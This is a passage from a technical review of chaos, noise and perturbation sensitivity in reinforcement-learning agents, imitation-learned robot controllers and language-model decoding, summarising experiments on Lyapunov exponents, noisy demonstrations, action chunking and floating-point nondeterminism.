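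This chaos also occurs without injected noise. In one example, a deterministic SAC agent controlled the walker from starting positions whose torso angles differed by up to 0.0005 degrees. The runs diverged after about 50 steps, and some collected much less reward than others.

But diverging movements do not always reduce reward. Young and Pugeault calculated a separate exponent for the reward, and on the simple tasks it was negative for all three agents, including Dreamer. Dreamer kept moving within a region of high reward instead of settling at one point. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward was also chaotic.

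A positive exponent also matters for training. Agents usually discount future reward, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Wang, Herbert and Gao, whom Young and Pugeault cite, proved that small changes to the policy are guaranteed to have a proportionate effect on total reward only if the largest exponent is below −ln γ. Above that value, the effect of a change can grow faster than the discount shrinks it. For the usual γ of 0.99, the threshold is 0.01, and Dreamer exceeded it on all seven tasks.

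The experiment cannot show that Dreamer's sampled state causes its chaos on the simple tasks, because Dreamer differs from SAC and TD3 in other ways. It also has memory and a learned world model, which they lack. Its networks differ in size and design, and it trained for one million steps while the others trained for five million. Any of these differences could make the loop less stable.

Young and Pugeault also do not say whether the paired Dreamer runs used the same random draws. If the draws differed, the exponent would partly measure the noise. The low values suggest that this effect was small. An exponent of 0.033 means that the gap between the runs grew by about 40%, or 0.00004, between rescalings, and independent draws would probably have pushed the runs further apart than that.

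### Penalizing divergence during training

Young and Pugeault then used Dreamer's randomness to make it more stable. From a given state, the world model generates three possible futures of up to 15 steps, with fresh random draws for each. The training objective has an added penalty equal to the variance between the three predicted states plus the variance between the three hidden states, summed over the steps.

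This penalizes the run-to-run spread to reduce the shared-noise gap. The two are related, because a system that amplifies perturbations also amplifies its own noise. But the policy can also reduce the spread by choosing less random actions or by staying in situations that the model predicts with confidence. Neither necessarily makes the loop more stable.

The table shows the largest exponent and the average reward, out of a maximum of 1,000.

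| Task | Exponent, usual Dreamer | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, usual Dreamer | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Pole, balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Pole, swing up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
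| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell on six tasks and rose on one, and only the point mass became stable. Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every observation in six of the tasks. The penalized agent collected significantly more reward than the usual agent in four of them and about the same in the other two (standing and the cheetah).

These gains do not match the changes in the exponents. Of those six tasks, standing had by far the largest drop in its exponent but no clear gain in reward under noise. Swinging up the pole had a clear gain even though its exponent rose. The penalty may have helped partly by producing better policies, since the reward for swinging up the pole rose by 85 points even without noise.

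A later method, *GIFT* (2026), fine-tunes trained policies with a different reward that penalizes divergence in every variable the agent observes. It cut the largest exponent by an order of magnitude while preserving performance on the original task. The paper attributes the chaos to rewards that leave much of the agent's behaviour unspecified. A reward for forward speed, for example, may not favour any particular way of moving the legs, so it provides no signal for correcting deviations that leave the speed unchanged.

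### Recurrent policies that return to a cycle

Other trained agents recover from perturbations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents in small grid mazes and in Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The policies used plain recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs) or Mamba, the state-space model from the previous section. After each episode, an agent restarted in the same maze or level but kept its memory, so it could use what it had learned.

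After several episodes, the agents settled into a repeated route, and their hidden states traced a closed loop. Li, Wu and colleagues then added random noise to the hidden state at a single step. In most tasks, the state left the loop briefly and returned to it. The researchers also followed pairs of runs for 1,000 steps and calculated the average rate at which they separated. This rate was mostly negative for trained networks and positive for networks with random weights, so training had produced the stability.

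Their explanation rests on a simple mathematical argument. Suppose that the observations repeat every T steps, and that each update shrinks the gap between two hidden states to at most a fraction c of its size. Over one full period, the gap shrinks to at most cᵀ of its original size, which is about 12% if c is 0.9 and T is 20. A standard theorem about shrinking maps then implies that the region where this holds contains exactly one cycle, and that every hidden state in the region converges to it.

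Perturbations shrink only locally. Li, Wu and colleagues also replayed recorded observations to 100,000 random hidden states, which settled onto many different cycles, most of which would have produced the wrong actions. A large enough perturbation could therefore move an agent's memory onto a cycle that is stable under the recorded observations but would not reproduce them in the real environment.

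The direction of a perturbation also matters. The same researchers identified the few directions in the hidden state most closely related to the agent's route through the maze. When they set these to the values of a well-adapted agent and randomized all the others, the agent skipped exploration and settled into the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomizing only the important directions removed the whole advantage. *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) also found that direction matters in policies trained to copy an expert, but mainly when the perturbation recurs at every step.

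Recovery took much longer in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish. Both contain enemies, projectiles or fish that the agent does not control and must continually react to in order to play well. The observations therefore do not settle into a regular pattern that could pull the hidden state back. Even so, the hidden state partly stabilized in some levels.

### How both results can hold

Differences between the tasks can explain why walkers are chaotic and maze agents are not. Each new episode puts the maze agent back at its starting position, which erases any difference in location and leaves only a difference in memory. The walker is not reset during its 1,000 steps. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that agents in continuous control may settle into other patterns, including chaotic ones.

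The type of action also matters. A maze agent can move in only four directions, so if it always takes the highest-scoring move, a small change in its hidden state usually doesn't affect its position, and the environment has nothing to amplify. The walker's actions are continuous, so even a tiny change in the hidden state or the observation slightly changes the force on a joint.

Sampling removes some of this protection. Suppose a perturbation shifts the action probabilities by 0.1 percentage points, and the perturbed and unperturbed runs share random numbers so that their actions agree as often as possible. They will still choose different actions about once in 1,000 steps. If the shift persists, the chance of at least one difference within 1,000 steps is 63%. A deterministic agent would choose the same action every time unless two actions were almost tied. Whether one different action matters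 depends on the environment. An agent in a maze can often walk back, but a player in Bossfight may be hit.

### Maximum-entropy training

Sampled actions can also make an agent more robust. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the family to which SAC belongs, trains the agent to maximize

total reward + α · (total entropy of its action choices),

where entropy measures how random the choices are and α sets how much this counts. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this protects against certain worst-case changes.

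Their first theorem concerns changes to the reward, and a choice between two actions shows how it works. Action 1 pays 2 and action 2 pays 1. An adversary who knows the agent's probabilities can lower the payments by amounts d₁ and d₂, subject to ln(e^d₁ + e^d₂) ≤ ε, where ε is the adversary's budget. The most damaging choice leaves the agent with an average payment of

ordinary average + entropy − ε.

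An agent that always takes action 1 has no entropy and receives 2 − ε under attack. The best mixture takes action 1 with probability 73%. Its ordinary average is only 1.73, but it receives 2.31 − ε under attack. Randomizing therefore lowers the reward by 0.27 in normal conditions and raises it by 0.31 in the worst case, because the adversary cannot concentrate on a single action.

The second theorem covers changes in the environment's dynamics and has more conditions. The reward must be positive, and the environment's randomness must have finite entropy. To be robust with respect to a given reward, the agent must train on a more pessimistic one, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a term for how unpredictable the next state is. The theorem gives a lower bound on the original reward under the worst dynamics in a certain set. For discrete actions, the size of this set is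 at least the total entropy of the policy, so substantial protection requires a large α.

This does not contradict the finding that SAC can be chaotic. In a deterministic simulator with continuous states, the entropy of the next state is minus infinity, so the theorem does not apply to Young and Pugeault's tasks. The theorem also limits the loss of reward but does not establish whether two runs stay close together. It does not cover noise in the sensors or hidden state.

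Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC with TD3 in a task where a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. SAC had learned many routes, and some of them still worked when a new obstacle appeared. TD3 always used the same route and hit the obstacle. When the researchers moved the puck in the middle of an episode, only the agent with the largest α could cope with large displacements. In a third task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging position for the hole. Both kinds of agent coped with small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy agent coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones.

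Adding the same amount of noise everywhere is less effective than varying it by situation. In a navigation task, an agent trained with SAC acted precisely near a penalized area and more randomly later. Fixed noise helped a standard agent get around a new obstacle, but also pushed it into the penalized area.

The evidence on sensor noise is mixed. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control two chaotic systems. They varied only the weight on entropy, training ten agents at each of five levels. The weight fell to zero during the first quarter of training, so all agents finished with the same objective.

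On the Lorenz system, a simple three-variable model of convection, more entropy made agents less sensitive to noise in their observations. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flames, robustness improved up to a certain level of entropy and then declined. In both systems, robustness tracked a measure based on the size of the network's weights, which limits how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input. Training noise had a similar effect on the recurrent networks in the previous section, where the benefit also came through the weights.

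SAC can be fragile when its sensors are noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), SAC's reward under observation noise fell to 30% of its noise-free level. At the highest noise levels, it did about as well as two agents that had performed worse than it without noise. Those agents limit how much information about the state reaches their actions, which limits the effect of a wrong observation. A high-entropy policy may lack this limit, because its action probabilities can still shift sharply when an observation changes.

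### Noise used only in training

Only one comparison varies both memory and training noise, and it is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025). Rodić trained four agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, covering each combination of with or without recurrent memory and with or without training noise. The noise was added to the observations, not to the hidden state. Each agent learned to balance a pole and to drive on a simulated motorway, with five training runs per task, and was then tested under observation noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5.

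On the pole task, the plain agent's score fell from nearly 500 without noise to about 160 at the highest noise level. The agent with memory had a nearly constant score, roughly 270 without noise and 290 at the highest level, so it did worse than the plain agent without noise but better at the highest level. On the motorway, memory also hurt at low noise and helped at high noise. Training noise helped there too. Without memory, the noise-trained agent still scored above 18 at the highest level, while the plain agent fell from about 30 to 10.

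The thesis supports little beyond this. Its summary measure divides each agent's average score by that agent's score without noise, which favours agents that score low without noise. The results section ranks the agents with memory highest on this measure, but the conclusion ranks the noise-trained agent without memory first. The thesis also gives conflicting values for the training noise (0.1 and 0.2), and its tables of statistical tests cover only the effect of memory.

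Training with the wrong kind of noise can make a controller less robust. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) discusses a classic control problem devised by John Doyle, in which random disturbances act on the system. Training with stronger disturbances reduces the robustness margin, the amount by which the real system can differ from the training system before the loop becomes unstable. Strong disturbances favour a controller that reacts forcefully to each new measurement, and such a controller is sensitive to small errors in the strength of its own actions, much like the agent with k = 1 above. The paper proposes training with random changes to the controller's commands instead, because these resemble the errors the controller needs to withstand.

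Noise in an agent's internal representation has had smaller effects. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) randomly hid some of the inputs or encoded features while training agents with world models. Across six navigation and driving tasks, the agents learned more slowly at first but reached similar or slightly higher scores, with less variation. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness to missing sensors, but the comparison measures scores and learning curves without tracing the effect of a perturbation.

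### Policies with a sampled memory

The most direct work on sampled hidden states used the noise to make training easier. The usual way to train a recurrent policy is to send the error signal back through every earlier step, which is slow and can make the signal explode or vanish. Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies*, avoid this by treating the next memory z(t+1) as something the agent chooses, like an action. The policy samples both from a joint distribution π(a(t), z(t+1) | s(t), z(t)), and the training signal is the average of

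(sum over t of ∇ log π(a(t), z(t+1) | s(t), z(t))) · (total reward).

Each term in the sum involves only one step. The policy learns which memories are useful by sampling different ones and observing the reward, so training does not require calculating how an early memory affects each later one.

With the usual method, the upper bound on this training signal's variance grows exponentially with episode length if the memory update can amplify changes. With a sampled memory, the bound grows only linearly. But the extra variance is inversely proportional to the variance of the memory noise, so very weak noise makes the signal unreliable. Here, noise limits amplification in the training calculation, which is separate from the shared-noise gap in the finished agent.

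Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with hidden velocities and, in some tests, randomly varied body weights. With long histories, training was much faster than with the usual method. The SAC and TD3 versions had slightly lower final performance, while the PPO version did better than its conventional counterpart. The sampled memory also did better in a task where the agent had to remember a goal after it disappeared from view.

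The method with extra randomness did slightly worse than the usual method with a ten-step history in a maze where touching a wall ended the episode. Al-Hafez and colleagues think the randomness made the agent touch the wall more often. An agent can correct many random errors later, but it can't correct one that ends the episode.

These results do not show whether a sampled memory dampens or amplifies a perturbation. The agents with sampled and deterministic memories also differed in how they trained, and the experiments did not follow a perturbation through paired runs. An earlier paper, *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021), varied only the noise by training a recurrent network with and without it in the gates that control when the memory changes. Prediction errors were the same, and stronger noise made the memory change less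 often. But the network only predicted the movement of billiard balls and did not control anything, and the test included no perturbations.

Apparently no one has published an experiment that turns only the noise in a control agent's hidden state on and off and measures the effect on a perturbation. Such an experiment would run one trained policy with and without the noise, each time comparing perturbed and unperturbed runs that share their random draws. It would also need agents trained without the noise, because a policy trained with noisy memory may depend on that noise. The mathematics does not predict the result, since additive noise in a nonlinear loop can either widen or shrink the gap between the perturbed and unperturbed runs.

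## Controllers that copy an expert: noise in the policy and in the training data

The agents in the previous section learned by trial and error, so their training included the consequences of their own mistakes. Many robots instead learn by imitating an expert, which can be a person operating the robot or another program. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, researchers record each state and the action the expert takes in it while performing the task, then train a network to predict the action from the state.

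The copy is never exact. A small error takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, into states for which it has no examples, and its next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error. Suppose that each action adds an error of 0.01 and that the loop of controller and environment multiplies any existing deviation by g:

deviation(t+1) = g · deviation(t) + 0.01.

Starting from zero, the deviation after 50 steps is 0.01·(g⁵⁰ − 1)/(g − 1). This is about 455 for g = 1.2, but for g = 0.9 it stays below 0.1 no matter how long the run is. If g = 1, so that deviations neither grow nor shrink, the errors add up to 0.5.

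### Why fixed noise does not rescue a smooth controller

When actions are separate choices, such as chess moves, a learner can match the expert exactly most of the time. Earlier theorems showed that imitation error then grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. With continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the learner's action is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially, even in problems that look easy.

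In their main theorem, the system and the expert are deterministic and smooth. The effects of a disturbance die out exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control. The learner does not know how the system works; it receives n recorded runs and cannot experiment. It can use any algorithm, but the resulting controller must be smooth and have no memory, and any noise the controller adds must have the same distribution in every state.

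For a certain family of such problems, the learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to about ε, which shrinks as n grows. But for every algorithm, the family contains a problem in which the expected extra cost of running the controller for H steps is at least

constant · min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(M·L²)),

where L limits how steeply the controller's average action can change with the state and M limits how sharply it can curve. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps and 17,000 for 200.

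The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. After the first step, the demonstrations vary only in the second of two coordinates. A controller that copies the expert must match its response to that coordinate, but doing so cancels the link between the coordinates that kept the first system stable without control. Stability then depends on a, the controller's response to the first coordinate, which cannot be determined from the demonstrations. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies a deviation in the first coordinate by 1.125 + a in one system and by −0.969 + a in the other. These factors differ by about 2.09, so for any a, at least one has a magnitude of 1.047 or more, and deviations grow in that system. A controller that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not copy the expert.

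Adding the same kind of noise in every state doesn't help, because the two systems are linear near the target. The shared-noise gap therefore grows as it would without noise, like the gap in the first section's linear example.

### Controllers that escape the theorem

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the escape routes with a simpler system,

x(t+1) = ±ρ·x(t) + u(t),

where u is the controller's action, ρ is greater than 1, and the learner does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. Take ρ = 1.2. Near zero, a smooth controller without memory responds roughly in proportion to x, and no single proportion works for both signs. But a controller that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x reaches zero within two steps, whichever sign is correct. A controller with memory can instead work out the sign from the system's first response. A deterministic controller without memory can also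 succeed if its response switches abruptly between the two rules as x gets closer to zero.

Randomness can also help if it depends on the state. Suppose the controller flips a coin at each step to choose between 1.2x and −1.2x. Half the time this removes the deviation, and half the time it multiplies it by 2.4. Starting from 0.01, only one run in 1,024 still has a deviation after ten steps, but in that run it has reached about 63. The average deviation across all runs is then 0.06 and keeps growing by 20% per step. If the loss from a deviation is capped at 1, the expected loss peaks at 0.025, after five steps. As with multiplicative noise in recurrent networks, the typical run improves while a few runs get much worse.

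A further theorem shows that this kind of protection is limited. For a broad class of smooth random controllers, rare runs still make the error grow exponentially, though up to a lower ceiling. If the system can be unstable without the expert's control and has enough state variables, the lower bound on worst-case error grows like 2^H up to a ceiling for every controller, with or without memory or randomness.

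Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the difficult stable system. Behaviour cloning controlled it worse as training went on, even though its prediction error on the expert's data kept falling. Random actions chosen independently of the state did better than all the learned controllers, because the system settles on its own. Diffusion policies, which use a diffusion model to generate actions, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning. They improved further when they executed four or eight actions at a time without using new measurements of the state in between.

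### Noise during the demonstrations

Noise can be more useful when it is added while the expert is demonstrating. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added noise to the expert's actions as the robot carried them out. This pushes the robot off course and the expert has to bring it back, so the recorded demonstrations include recoveries. An older method, DAgger, lets the learner control the robot and has the expert supply the right action for each state the robot reaches. This can be tedious for people and dangerous for a physical robot.

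Laskey and colleagues matched the noise to the learner's errors. When four people used this method to teach a robot to grasp objects in clutter, the robot performed 62% better on average than with behaviour cloning. With a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, whereas DAgger puts the learner in control, and its learners collected 80% less reward than the expert. The theory assumes that the noise does not change how the expert acts, which may not hold for people.

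Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that a simpler version prevents exponential error. The expert performs half the runs undisturbed. In the other half, the robot executes the expert's action plus random noise of scale σ that favours no direction, but the recording contains the action without the noise. A controller trained on both halves satisfies

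error when running ≤ constant · (T/σ²) · error on the demonstrations,

where T is the number of steps and both errors are sums of squares. The bound is linear in T, and the system can be unstable without control. The expert must be deterministic, have no memory and stabilize the system exponentially. The expert, the learned controller and the system must be smooth, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. This is compatible with the lower bound for unstable systems, which applies to learners that see only undisturbed demonstrations.

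Noise in the actions covers the right states for training because the learner's errors also enter through the actions. The feedback loop amplifies the noise and the errors in the same directions, so the noisy runs spread out most where errors would grow fastest. The training data therefore contain the most information about recovery in those directions.

The training data must also include the undisturbed runs. Suppose the expert moves straight to a target and stays there. In a system with many control inputs, random pushes usually leave the noisy runs about σ away from the target and almost never at it. A controller could match every noisy run perfectly and still act wrongly at the target, where the undisturbed expert spends most of its time. A single undisturbed run would reveal the mistake.

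Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cheetah and humanoid, in runs of 300 steps. On the cheetah, they tried noise levels up to σ = 1, which changes each of the six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. With strong enough noise, the copied controller performed about as well as controllers trained with DAgger or the method of Laskey and colleagues, although all its data came from a single round of collection. For the humanoid, they limited σ to 0.25 so that falls would not shorten the recordings too much. Once there were enough noisy runs, the share of runs without noise made little difference.

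The theorem may not fully explain the cheetah result. The expert was an SAC agent, and Young and Pugeault found that SAC agents were chaotic on a similar cheetah task. If this expert was chaotic too, it did not meet the theorem's stability condition.

### Noise that teaches correction and noise that blurs the action

The benefit also depended on which actions the researchers recorded. In one comparison on the cheetah, the robot executed noisy actions in every run. The learner trained on the actions the expert had chosen improved, but the result was "catastrophic" for the learner trained on the actions with the noise included.

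Noise helps a controller learn to correct errors when it moves the robot into a new state and the recording shows the right action for that state. If the noise is recorded as part of the expert's choice, it only makes the recorded action less accurate. The learner can average out this inaccuracy, but with an error of 0.4 in each recorded command, it would need about 1,600 examples from almost the same state to estimate the right command to within 0.01.

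Noise in the recorded actions can do even more harm when runs are long. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert that takes a random action with probability η at each step, when the recordings don't show which actions were random. Even if the learner knows η and the distribution of the random actions, the number of recorded runs it needs in the worst case grows like (1 − η)^−(H+2) for runs of H steps. For η = 0.2 and 50 steps, this factor is more than 100,000, and only about one run in 70,000 contains no random action.

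If the learner can instead ask the same noisy expert about states it reaches itself, the required number grows only with the square of H. A random answer then spoils one example but doesn't change the rest of the run. Sriraman and colleagues also trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using a teacher model whose word choices they had made much more random. Their version of learning from the teacher's feedback did far better than training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers.

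People can also demonstrate recoveries deliberately, without random noise. In *RaC* (2025), people who take over from a robot steer it back to a familiar state before showing it how to complete the task. The robot learns to retry, which takes longer but reduces compounding error. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) creates recoveries from existing recordings, using noise that matches the controller's estimated errors, so it needs no new demonstrations from the expert. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) generates altered observations with compatible actions, and learns how to vary both from the demonstrations.

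### Experts with memory and action chunking

Many robots now use action chunking, in which the controller predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them before observing the state again. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks keep the error within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, for runs of any length. This holds if the system is stable on its own and the learned controller is stable in the model of the system that it implicitly relies on. Chunking failed badly on the cheetah, which is unstable without control, but noisy demonstrations helped.

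Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue instead that chunking helps mainly by compensating for a controller's lack of memory. Human experts pause, plan and remember what they have already tried, but most controllers receive only the last one or two camera images. A controller that replans at every step may therefore repeat a pause or an alignment movement indefinitely, and executing a whole chunk carries it past that point. In a simulated task of screwing a leg into a table, controllers trained on 200 or more demonstrations from an expert with no such memory did best when they replanned at every step. With only 100 demonstrations, executing four actions at a time was best, which suggests that compounding error matters more when data are scarce.

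Zeng and colleagues also tested noisy demonstrations on this task, using a scripted expert with hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements. They varied the noise level and added noise to between 10% and 40% of the runs. The highest level had a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, compared with 25 millimetres for the expert's ordinary movements. Some moderate settings raised the success rate, while badly chosen ones lowered it.

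An expert's memory can make noisy data ambiguous even when the recording contains the intended action. The expert that Zeng and colleagues used moves through the task in stages and does not return to an earlier one. If noise pushes the arm back just after a change of stage, the recordings can contain different actions for nearly the same position, and the controller's input does not show which stage the expert was in. The arm's velocity normally hints at the expert's next action, but under noise it also reflects the random pushes. Zeng and colleagues therefore removed velocity from the input and gave the controller only one image at a time.

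Zeng and colleagues expected this second effect to be small and did not consider the experiment a clean test. The controllers predicted whole chunks of actions, and the later actions in each recorded chunk responded to states that the noise had already changed. The experiment also did not include an expert without memory for comparison, so it cannot show how much these ambiguities reduced the benefit of the noise.

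Randomness in the running controller can also help. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) made controllers trained to predict chunks choose a single action at each step from a randomly delayed observation. These controllers matched ordinary chunking in all the simulated and real tasks tested. They attribute this to an effect like that of combining several models, because the controller has learned a separate relationship between observation and action for each delay. Unlike the fixed noise in the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues, the random delay has an effect on the action that depends on how much the scene has changed since the observation.

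## Language models: small perturbations and repetition loops at different temperatures

Like the controllers in the previous section, a language model has to work with the results of its own earlier choices. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z(i) and the temperature is T, its probability is

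p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / (sum of e^(z(j)/T) over all tokens j).

A low temperature magnifies the differences between the tokens' scores, so the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. In ordinary generation, the model calculates the scores deterministically from the text so far, and only the choice of token uses random numbers.

### One close choice

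Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen, and the first token's score exceeds the second's by g. At temperature T, the first token's probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). The table shows the effect of a perturbation that changes g from +0.02 to −0.02.

| Temperature | First token, before | First token, after | Distribution distance | Two unperturbed runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
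| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 76.2% | 21.0% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 50.0% |

As in the first section's example of two nearly tied words, the perturbation completely switches greedy decoding's choice, while sampling dampens the effect, more strongly at higher temperatures. But at temperature 1, two unperturbed runs with independent draws already disagree half the time, so for a user who wants the same text every time, the noise is a far bigger problem than the perturbation. The disagreement also matters for refusals and attacks, where one bad answer among many may count as a failure.

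When the choice is not close, sampling instead adds a small risk that the runs will differ. If the same perturbation moves the gap from 3.02 to 2.98, the greedy choice stays the same, but at temperature 1 about one in 550 pairs of runs will differ even with shared random numbers.

These two effects can cancel exactly. Sampling between two tokens is equivalent to adding a random number, with a spread proportional to T, to the gap between their scores and then choosing greedily. The perturbation changes the choice only if the random number brings the gap close to zero. If the gaps in a text were spread evenly over a range much wider than T, the expected number of changed tokens would be the same at every temperature, because sampling would lower the risk of a change at near-ties and raise it by the same total amount at other tokens. Real gaps are not spread evenly, so whether sampling increases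 or reduces the number of changed tokens depends on the model and the text.

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws but does not guarantee identical runs. Computers round as they add, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the shape of the batch affects that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these small differences can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close. Another user's request can therefore act as a perturbation. In an illustration from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a rounding difference changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter".

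Du (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware. Whether a token switched between formats depended mainly on the gap between the top two scores. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not predict whether the token switched. Du then recalculated only the final scores in 32-bit precision whenever the gap was small. On one type of processor, this raised the share of exactly matching outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

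Such differences can noticeably change test results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One test used the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest with 30 problems a year. On these problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16 had a standard deviation of up to 9%, or nearly three problems. In 32-bit precision, the variation was close to zero. A single greedy run in 16-bit precision is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much harm sampling does.

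### Texts that separate at one token

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) followed a deliberate perturbation through whole texts generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that writes out its intermediate steps before answering. They added a random change of length about 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, and decoded greedily.

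In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs at first produced identical text. The perturbation was visible only in the hidden states, where the difference between the runs sometimes shrank. Eventually the perturbation changed the outcome of a close choice between tokens, and the texts differed by one token. After that, each run had different text as input, and the runs separated quickly until they were about as far apart as possible.

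The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is negative at first and becomes positive only when the tokens differ, whereas the perturbation in the first section's linear example grows exponentially at a steady rate. Exponential curves fitted the measured distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also counted the tokens before the first difference. Their experiment is good evidence that small changes can lead to different texts, but it does not give a reliable growth rate to compare across temperatures.

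Within a single pass through the network, the perturbation grew in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last ones. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, can both enlarge a perturbation. Normalization, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size, counteracts this growth. The layer measurements were similar in a second, 3.8-billion-parameter model, but the comparison of whole texts used only the smaller model.

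Attention also carries the perturbation from one token to the next. When attention was limited to the current token, the texts never separated. When it covered only a few recent tokens, the texts separated almost at once. With an intermediate window, the first new tokens were the same in both runs and gradually displaced the perturbed prompt from the window, so the runs stayed identical. With a large window, the prompt remained inside it and the texts separated after a delay.

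Jaca and colleagues also generated text at a temperature of 0.6 and found that a geometric pattern they associate with chaos broke down in the last layer's hidden states. They conclude that random token choices suppress the chaotic dynamics. But the pattern describes the shape of individual runs, not the gap between two runs with the same random draws. The noise may have hidden the pattern without making the model less sensitive to perturbations.

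### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Some recent methods avoid choosing a token at all. Soft Thinking, for example, feeds the model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified version of this loop:

next input = sum over all tokens i of p(i) · e(i),

where e(i) is the embedding of token i. The model sees a fixed prompt followed by only the latest average, whereas in ordinary generation it sees a growing text.

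Temperature here changes the weights in the average, but the loop draws no random numbers, so two runs from the same start are identical apart from rounding. Jones's findings about temperature are therefore about how it changes a deterministic system, and are not evidence that noise dampens or amplifies perturbations.

For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, one step multiplies a small change in the input by

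(1/T) · Σ · J.

Here J is the Jacobian of the network's final hidden state with respect to its input. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the current probabilities, and it is large when several tokens with very different embeddings each have substantial probability.

For two tokens whose embeddings are a distance d apart, the factor Σ/T has size p(1 − p)·d²/T, where p is the probability of one of them. If their scores differ by 1, this is 0.0005·d² at temperature 0.1, 0.20·d² at temperature 1 and 0.025·d² at temperature 10. Growth is weak at low temperatures because one token dominates the average, and at high temperatures because the probabilities hardly respond to the scores. But if the scores are equal, the factor is d²/(4T), which increases without limit as the temperature falls.

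Jones proved that above a certain temperature, the loop always shrinks the gaps between runs, so every run converges to the same state. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, so the threshold is extremely high, at least 2,700 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. In long temperature sweeps of four unmodified models, chaos occurred only between about 0.6 and 1.9, and in parts of that range the loop instead settled into a repeating cycle.

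To test the effect of rounding, Jones took 192 chaotic and 192 periodic settings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each combining a temperature with a fixed vector added to the model's internal state. Jones ran each setting twice in 64-bit precision from the same start, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations into batches. Late in the run, the leading tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic settings but only 7 of the periodic ones. When the shapes of the calculations stayed the same, the runs matched in every bit, which confirms that rounding caused the differences.

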